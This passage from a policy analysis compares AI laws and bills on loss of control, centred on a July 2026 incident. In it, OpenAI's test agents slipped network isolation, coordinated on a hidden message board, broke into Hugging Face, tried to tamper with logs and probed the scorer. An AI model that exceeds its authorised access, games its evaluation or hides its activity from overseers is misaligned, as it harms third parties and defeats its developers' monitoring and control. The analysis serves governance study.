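Experts disagree about how far the EU can influence companies based elsewhere. Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks the Act has faltered because the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of it and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Others point out that a developer can give European customers more paperwork without changing the model. That approach doesn't work for safety measures built into the model, because a separate version for Europe would be expensive. A developer that made its model easier to shut down to satisfy the EU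 would probably sell the same model everywhere.

### California and other states

California's SB 53 applies to many of the leading developers because they are based there. The law, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, which matters because a company can lose control of a model it has never released.

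The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers therefore have to plan specifically for loss of control.

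The definition of loss of control is narrower for incident reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to a rented server and its developer needed a week to shut it down, but nobody got hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report this as loss of control.

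The developer might have to report the incident for another reason. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the definition also covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls. The deception doesn't have to injure anyone, but in California it must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. The developer is usually the first to judge whether it increases the risk that much.

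Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU and Californian rules, which found that neither requires developers to report near misses. Neither has a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually, or to treat an incident as more urgent because its harm would be irreversible. The EU's code defines near misses, but a developer has to act on one only if it believes the near miss has materially undermined its case that the model is safe.

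New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish such frameworks. This approach is light enough to have survived political opposition to AI regulation, but it leaves the most important decision, how much risk of losing control is too much, to the company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but the state's law sets no limit on that risk.

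Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Sponsors of the federal bills have borrowed from California's law, which supports this argument to some extent.

### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, no US federal law required frontier developers to keep their models under control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

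| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Announced on December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |

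The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. In July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced its rules on frontier models as a separate bill, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The draft also included a study of content moderation, disclosure rules for mass layoffs caused by AI, and a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. A bill about AI alone can therefore also tie safety rules to unrelated disputes. Separating the frontier rules may have helped the sponsors introduce them quickly, but it didn't get them passed, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

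The July bill closely followed California's law. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) has the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but distinguishes larger developers by their spending on AI development instead of their revenue. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) likewise sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

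The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address loss of control. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a full draft. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This liability rule suits loss of control because victims wouldn't have to find a malicious user to blame, although compensation can't undo permanent harm.

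The draft is also the first bill to deal directly with AI that builds better AI. If models did most AI research, people might understand each new model less and have less time to correct it. The draft would therefore let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

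Two narrower bills cover parts of the same problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). That requirement matches the narrow definition of keeping control almost exactly. But a switch would do little against a model that had already copied itself elsewhere, or whose behaviour gave its developer no reason to use the switch until it was too late. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop later models by themselves. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The bill would help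 the government notice the danger, but other laws would be needed to limit it.

The executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that the SI Force, a White House group, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A later administration could drop such measures more easily than it could get a statute repealed.

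The SAFE AI Act's greatest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills that hasn't passed by then will have to be introduced again.

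## Which rules applied when AI agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. By then California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the UN General Assembly had just kept its counter-terrorism text for another three years. The break-in therefore tested both AI laws and common frameworks.

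### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model has to find and use a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the agents could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

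OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and one another. They got around both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for answers. The test's difficulty helps explain why they did this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

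METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

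The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, and OpenAI's version of the scoring software never checked how an agent had found its answer. But the agents expected the software to reject answers obtained by cheating, so much of what they did next was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
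| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; its repairs also wipe the board |
| July 8 | With tests running again, the agents rebuild the board |
| July 11–12 | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices unusual activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
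| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

OpenAI says it discovered the break-in through its own monitoring and then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI did not find out until days after the break-in.

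Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI's staff could still shut the agents down, and they began stopping the tests on July 19. Before that, they could not correct behaviour they had not noticed or understood. The incident would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and acknowledged that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions.

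### Frameworks built around rivals, terrorists and weapons

The February 2024 edition of the US technology list was in force that July. It was written for federal agencies and did not identify a source of harm or an event that triggers a duty. The White House can change the AI entries separately, and it added some on controlling AI four weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Research on these subjects might eventually help prevent a similar incident, but the new list wouldn't have required OpenAI to do anything either.

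Export controls guard against foreign rivals and apply when controlled items go abroad, so OpenAI needed no licence to test its own model on its own computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security can revise its AI rules separately and did so on November 19, four months after the break-in became public, but the revision still addressed only hostile users.

The UN's counter-terrorism resolution was even less relevant to the case. In it, the UN asks states to consider measures against terrorists, but the agents were trying to pass a test and had no political aim.

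The draft rules on autonomous weapons are a closer match. Under two of the recommended measures, a system can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and people can deactivate it in time. Agents that abandon an exercise to attack a real company would violate the first. But the draft's duties fall on states and their armed forces, and OpenAI was not testing a weapon for any army. Governments can revise the draft separately from the convention's other rules, but it would still be about weapons.

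### What AI law required of OpenAI

Before the break-in, SB 53 already required OpenAI, as a large frontier developer, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and give the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of the published framework, the company may also have violated SB 53.

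It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in under SB 53. The incident caused no known death or injury, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, since Greenblatt writes that agents tried to tamper with logs. But the agents were mainly targeting the automated scorer, and the deception would also have had to materially increase catastrophic risk. No SB 53 report about the break-in has become public, though OpenAI may still have filed one, because California doesn't have to publish such reports.

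The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI never offered the research model to anyone. The Act applies more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part. Agents running on it copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. For that model, OpenAI had to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report the incident to the European AI Office if it was serious enough. In July, the European Commission could not yet fine developers.

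In late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, an OpenAI team saw some of the warning signs. Schwab and colleagues note that neither California's AI law nor the EU's requires developers to report near misses. The episode gives California and the EU a reason to amend these laws, which both can do without reopening rules on other technologies.

But such a duty might not have been enough, because a company can't usefully report what it has not understood. According to OpenAI, the managers who dealt with the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. METR's proposal goes further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under it, AI companies would log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by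 independent researchers.

METR's investigation of the break-in shows why independence matters. OpenAI limited it to events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at the company, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not query the model mainly responsible. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions it pointed out. Even so, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong argued that the law should force companies to accept investigations after sufficiently severe incidents.

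### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

The complaint's title page cites two laws, neither written for AI. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) quotes Bonta's view that it also covers "new, creative, and cutting-edge forms" of misconduct. The second, public nuisance law, lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but the state can treat a breach of another law as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition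 Law.

Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure testing while it used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. His nuisance claim is that this conduct put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. According to the complaint and Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct.

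The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". On this view, a careless company caused the harm, and ordinary law works well because a court can give orders to a company without deciding whether an AI system had escaped human control.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that it cooperated. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

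According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators in Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Regulators would normally hope to get such a count from incident reports. They can also subpoena it, but a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to reveal as little as possible.

The deception claim also depends on what OpenAI had promised. A developer that had said nothing about its testing would be harder to sue for deception. SB 53 may help because it requires large developers to publish safety commitments, which the state can then compare with their conduct.

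Criminal law fits less well because computer crime laws generally require that a person meant to gain access. One agent described the attack in its reasoning log as "arguably unauthorized". That would be damaging evidence against a human employee, but a court can't convict an AI agent, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing recklessly, not of ordering the attack.

California did already have one safeguard that wasn't an AI law. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments. One was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state could demand this because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure, so this approach would not work with every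 developer.

### The federal inquiry and a private suit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by September 30, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). On October 14 it sent both companies subpoenas. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) describes demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make executives testify.

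The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC, like Bonta, is comparing what the companies promised with what they did. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, so it did not need a new law to start investigating. But consumer protection is a slightly awkward basis for this case, because the immediate victim was another company and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

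In November, four non-profit groups filed a separate Californian suit against nearly the whole frontier AI industry, under the same broad statute that Bonta used. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups argue that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems. They cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

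### The frameworks compared

In the table, "documented" means official records or published reports support the entry. "Reading" means an interpretation of the rule that no court or regulator has confirmed for this incident.

| Framework | Did it apply? | Who has the duty? | Before the break-in | After the break-in | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US technology list | No | Federal agencies | Nothing | Nothing | Reading |
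| Export controls | No | Mainly exporters | Nothing | Nothing | Reading |
| UN counter-terrorism resolution | No | States | Nothing | Nothing | Reading |
| Draft rules on autonomous weapons | No | States and armed forces | Nothing | Nothing | Reading |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in part | OpenAI | Follow a published safety framework; summarise risks of internal use | Report the incident, if it met the test for deception | Duties documented; application is a reading |
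| EU AI Act | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol; doubtful for the research model | OpenAI | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Report the incident, if serious enough | Duties documented; application is a reading |
| 2025 agreement with California | Yes | OpenAI | Have a committee review each model's safety and security | The same | Agreement documented; application is a reading |
| Californian unfair competition and nuisance law | The state says so; no ruling yet | OpenAI | Avoid misleading or endangering the public | Answer subpoenas; obey any court order | Suit and subpoenas documented |
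| Federal consumer protection law | Under investigation | OpenAI and Anthropic | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Hand over documents | Subpoenas documented |

### How much one case can show

The results in the top half of the table depend largely on the choice of incident. The case involved no terrorist, foreign buyer or weapon, so the frameworks built around those did not apply. If a terrorist group had stolen the same model and used it against Hugging Face, the UN resolution would have covered the attack, and Bonta might have found it harder to blame OpenAI.

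The case also doesn't show that common frameworks caused the gap. California had written a law for AI alone, with loss of control in mind, and that law may still not have required a report because its threshold was death or injury. That threshold didn't result from regulating AI alongside quantum computers or drones.

General law could be enforced, but mainly after the harm was done. Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and a court may take much longer to order any changes. The threat of a lawsuit can make developers more careful in advance, but only if they expect someone to find out. Hugging Face noticed this attack and announced it. An agent that escaped from a test without affecting anyone else's computers would leave no victim to complain, and the public might never hear of it.

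## Are there good reasons to keep AI in a common framework?

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under two laws that don't mention AI, which is how many opponents of AI-specific rules think regulation should work. They also argue that technologies combine, that existing agencies already have staff and powers, and that rules written for AI soon go out of date. Some of these arguments support common frameworks, while others support rules that name no technology.

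### Rules that name no technology

The case for technology-neutral rules is that people need protection from harms, whatever method causes them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that laws aimed at a harm or a bad actor adapt better than laws aimed at a technology, because statutes stay the same while technology changes. When FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, issued a notice on AI in 2024, it created no new duties and reminded firms that its existing rules applied. Courts have also punished lawyers under existing rules for filing briefs with material that AI had invented.

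In an article for the think tank CEPA, the consultant Brian Williamson adds that neutral rules allow the safer option to be used. If regulators set strict standards for software that prescribes medicine but not for doctors, patients may miss out on the software even where it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. Williamson also thinks governments worried about mass surveillance may need a surveillance law rather than an AI law, since the limits should be the same whether people or machines search the database.

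*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) uses EU law on genetically modified crops to show how companies can get around a law that targets a technique. The law targets crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, in which scientists combine genetic material in the laboratory. Seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, in which they expose plants to chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes and keep the plants with useful traits. These crops are still genetically altered, and the random changes may be at least as risky for food safety and the environment as changes made with recombinant DNA technology. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations" because they comply with the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. AI developers could similarly work around a law that defined AI by one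 training method.

The crop example is a good argument against narrow definitions, but not for common frameworks. A common framework that lists AI, 3D printing and drones isn't technology-neutral. It names more technologies than an AI law does, and each entry can go out of date in the same way.

Critics of technology-neutral rules reply that these rules work only when there is an identifiable user and a harm that the law already defines. Loss of control may involve neither, unlike fraud committed with a chatbot. Suppose one company publishes a model's weights, a second modifies the model, and a third runs it as an agent, and the agent copies itself to rented servers without damaging anything. Nobody has misused the model, and there is no victim who could sue. If damage follows, courts will have to work out which company's changes caused it, which Wang and colleagues expect to be slow and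 expensive. Liability also usually requires that the harm was foreseeable, which is one reason courts don't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people organise by phone.

The Hugging Face case was simpler, because OpenAI had trained the main model, set up the test and run the agents. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators should treat such events as ordinary failures of safeguards, and that talk of "rogue" agents helps a company present its own decisions as an unforeseeable accident. This is persuasive when a company runs its own model, so the lack of a malicious user is less of a problem than critics suggest. The lack of a defined harm is more serious, because general law gives a company little reason to report an escape that hurt nobody.

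Wang and colleagues generally prefer neutral rules, but they accept technology-specific ones as a last resort under three conditions:

1. Neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for the risk.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the specific rule outweigh its potential harms.

One of their models is nuclear safety, where governments restrict access to materials and prescribe how plants operate, because a lawsuit can't undo the harm from a meltdown. They name loss of control over advanced AI as a comparable danger. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is more sceptical of government regulators but also finds that rules on the use of AI are not enough for frontier AI. Only the developer can take main responsibility for some of the necessary work, such as developing methods to keep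 a model under control.

### Is AI a "normal technology"?

The best-known case that existing institutions can handle AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

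The argument for a common framework rests largely on AI changing society slowly. A new AI method changes society only once people build products with it and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because a system must first work reliably on less important tasks. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Most high-risk industries also have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI.

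Catastrophic misalignment is when an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which.

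They therefore favour policies that help whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences outside the model. They also prefer several regulators, ideally in competition, to a single one in charge of everything, although they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

The events of 2026 contradict part of this argument. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted the research model, so slow adoption and cautious buyers offered no protection. The agents were also good enough at hacking to break into a real company. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and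 underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

OpenAI also changed its view. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first regarded the break-in mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Kapoor and Narayanan still defend their main position. They write that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and that the agents were bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm when their behaviour became public. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, with obvious failures, governments have time to react.

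Whether companies and governments would use that time is less certain. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises that the Institute for Security and Technology ran in April and June 2025 to simulate loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. The institute found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. The results of an exercise depend partly on the scenario its designers choose, but OpenAI's real response was also slow. It shut down the research models on July 23 but did not find a last running copy until July 29, which Nguyen and colleagues count as 64 days after the first warning signs on May 26. They see no evidence that people could not have controlled the agents, but OpenAI had at least some difficulty with control, since it missed a running copy for six days.

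Other evidence from 2026 supports the "normal technology" view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers frontier agents wrote in a test of open-ended AI research. They take this as a sign that AI can't yet automate research on itself, and plan to repeat the test with newer models. The result makes a sudden leap in capabilities less likely for now, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because agents don't need to be good researchers to escape from a test.

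The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument about slow economic change but not the one about risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he considers AI abnormal because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers didn't expect, which could justify a government keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan answer him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before harm occurs, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

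The point about responsibility is strong for misuse, where a criminal does the damage but the company that made the tool bears the restrictions. It doesn't apply when a company loses control of its own agents. By September 2026, even Kapoor and Narayanan, the best-known defenders of existing institutions, wanted policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and to set standards for how those companies organise safety.

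### Where AI meets biology

Of these arguments, the one about combining technologies, often called convergence, supports common frameworks most directly. Making a biological weapon requires an idea, a genetic design, materials, a laboratory, tests and a way to spread the result. Wang and colleagues call this sequence a risk chain. Biosecurity rules mostly control the physical steps, for example by screening orders of genetic material and licensing researchers who work with dangerous organisms. These rules work because the physical steps are difficult.

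AI could undermine safeguards against biological weapons in three ways. It could combine the early steps of developing a weapon, such as reviewing the literature and designing experiments, into one. It could find a way to make a weapon from uncontrolled materials. It could also make the remaining steps faster and cheaper. A regulator who examined only the model might see software that answers biology questions, while a biosecurity official might see only a legal order for ordinary supplies. Under separate regimes, both could therefore miss the danger.

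Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from the same steps that governments should strengthen biosecurity itself. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence, so it requires no rule about AI. This is a good reason to screen orders, but less convincing if AI finds a recipe that uses none of the materials on the screeners' lists.

In practice, common frameworks have made little use of their advantage in dealing with combinations of technologies. The UN's counter-terrorism resolution lists AI and 3D printing together but doesn't discuss what a terrorist could do with both. The American rule on outbound investment does better because it sets a stricter compute limit for biological data. But California's SB 53, written for AI alone, also covers models that give expert help with weapons of mass destruction. Legislators can deal with a combination under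 either kind of framework if someone is responsible for examining how the steps connect.

### Staff, powers and political support

Existing agencies can act before a legislature agrees on new rules. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police at once, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by early November, but Nguyen and colleagues could already list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

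*Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* (Barrington, 2025) would build on existing regulators' expertise by leaving AI in nuclear plants to nuclear regulation and AI for drug discovery to pharmaceutical regulation. A reactor inspector knows better than most AI specialists what a reactor failure would do. Existing agencies also have budgets, legal powers and supporters in the legislature, and the label "emerging" can help them get more money. A new body has to obtain these first, and few of the AI bodies in Schwab and colleagues' survey have enforcement powers.

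However, agencies that regulate a particular industry have little authority over what happens before a model reaches it. A drug regulator can reject evidence that a company produced with AI, but it can't supervise the tests that the AI developer runs a year earlier. OpenAI's research model was not meant for any industry. Barrington's argument also fits other harms better, since she mainly discusses deepfakes, fraud and disinformation, which she considers old harms that AI makes larger and faster.

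Agencies also need information, and the technology newsletter Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish as much detail about the break-in as it did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their preferred approach requires many agencies to work together, which the US federal government does badly after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities for a veto.

### How AI laws age

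Laws written for AI have their own problems, including definitions that group very different systems together. Wang and colleagues describe a New Mexico bill that covered both systems that produce content and systems that make predictions, and required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A bank can list those factors for a credit-scoring system that weighs income and debts, but nobody can list them for a chatbot trained on trillions of words.

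A law on AI alone can still bundle very different things, as a common framework does. The Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* argues, for example, that mass unemployment and new biological weapons should not share a policy framework merely because AI could cause both. It favors a patchwork of narrower laws that legislators update regularly.

Compute thresholds avoid some of these disputes because developers can count operations, but the thresholds become less meaningful as developers learn to get more capability from each operation. Ball estimates that efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year, which would let a developer reach the same capabilities a year later with a fifth as many operations. The table applies this estimate to a model with one trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens.

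| When a developer trains the model | Operations needed for the same capabilities | Above California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>? | Above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| In one year | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Yes |
| In two years | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |

The model trained two years from now would be as capable of hacking as today's, but it would fall below both thresholds. Ball's estimate is rough, but slower progress would only delay this.

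The thresholds also start to cover companies that legislators never meant to regulate. Ball expects the combination of better methods and cheaper computing to make a given capability about ten times cheaper within a year. If better methods account for a factor of five, the price of computing must halve each year. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that costs $100 million today would then cost $12.5 million in three years, which much smaller firms could afford. California limits this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue.

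Developers have also found ways to improve a model's answers after training. A reasoning model, for example, writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a model with one trillion weights uses about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If the model first writes 99,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is 2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, a hundred times as much. The added reasoning may make the answer far better without changing the model's training compute.

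*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why companies became interested in this method. Leading models already used about 15 trillion tokens of training text, and one estimate put the world's total supply at around 300 trillion. Caputo notes that experts disagreed about whether the returns from larger training runs were falling, but he thinks lawyers might have to stretch the EU AI Act's phrase about "cumulative" training compute quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable. Ball writes that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier.

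Legislators can reduce the risk of AI rules becoming outdated. The European Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, and it has to keep the criteria up to date. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, so that the rules cover everything a frontier developer trains and how it operates internally. That approach would clearly have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model. Common frameworks have this problem too, since the compute limits in the American rule on outbound investment will also become outdated.

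### A common list with an AI annex

Governments could also combine the two approaches. They could, for example, keep a common text for what the technologies share and put the AI provisions in an annex with its own review date and vote, much as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols.

An annex might have helped most in the UN's 2026 counter-terrorism review. The General Assembly could have kept the main resolution unchanged and still voted on new wording about terrorist use of AI. The American and Islamic proposals on AI would no longer have been tied to disputes over gender or the burning of the Quran. But governments would still have disagreed about AI-assisted surveillance, and a bloc could have refused to discuss the annex until it got its way on the main text. An annex on terrorism would also have left out loss of control over AI.

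### Duties triggered by what a system does

Regulators can also attach a duty to a property or an event, whatever the technology. Financial regulators did something similar after the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. They introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, whether people or programs are selling.

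A law on agent autonomy could apply to anyone who runs a system that pursues a task over many steps without human approval. If the system went beyond the access its operator had authorised, the operator would have to stop it and notify an authority within, say, three days. Developers couldn't avoid this duty by using less training compute or a new training method.

In the Hugging Face case, the duty would have begun on May 26, when an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet against the rules. OpenAI had a second opportunity to stop the test on June 27, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a monitoring tool raised an alert that day because something was probing OpenAI's research network for open connections. Researchers traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. Under a legal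 duty to stop it, OpenAI might still have broken the law or misjudged the alert, but it could not have treated stopping as optional.

Drawing the line is difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that laws which recognise only full automation and full human control discourage companies from trying anything in between. Ordinary software also exceeds its permissions through harmless errors, so the authority could receive thousands of trivial reports. Legislators could exclude minor cases, but requiring death or injury, as California does for loss of control, would exclude this incident too.

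### An AI regulator that advises the others

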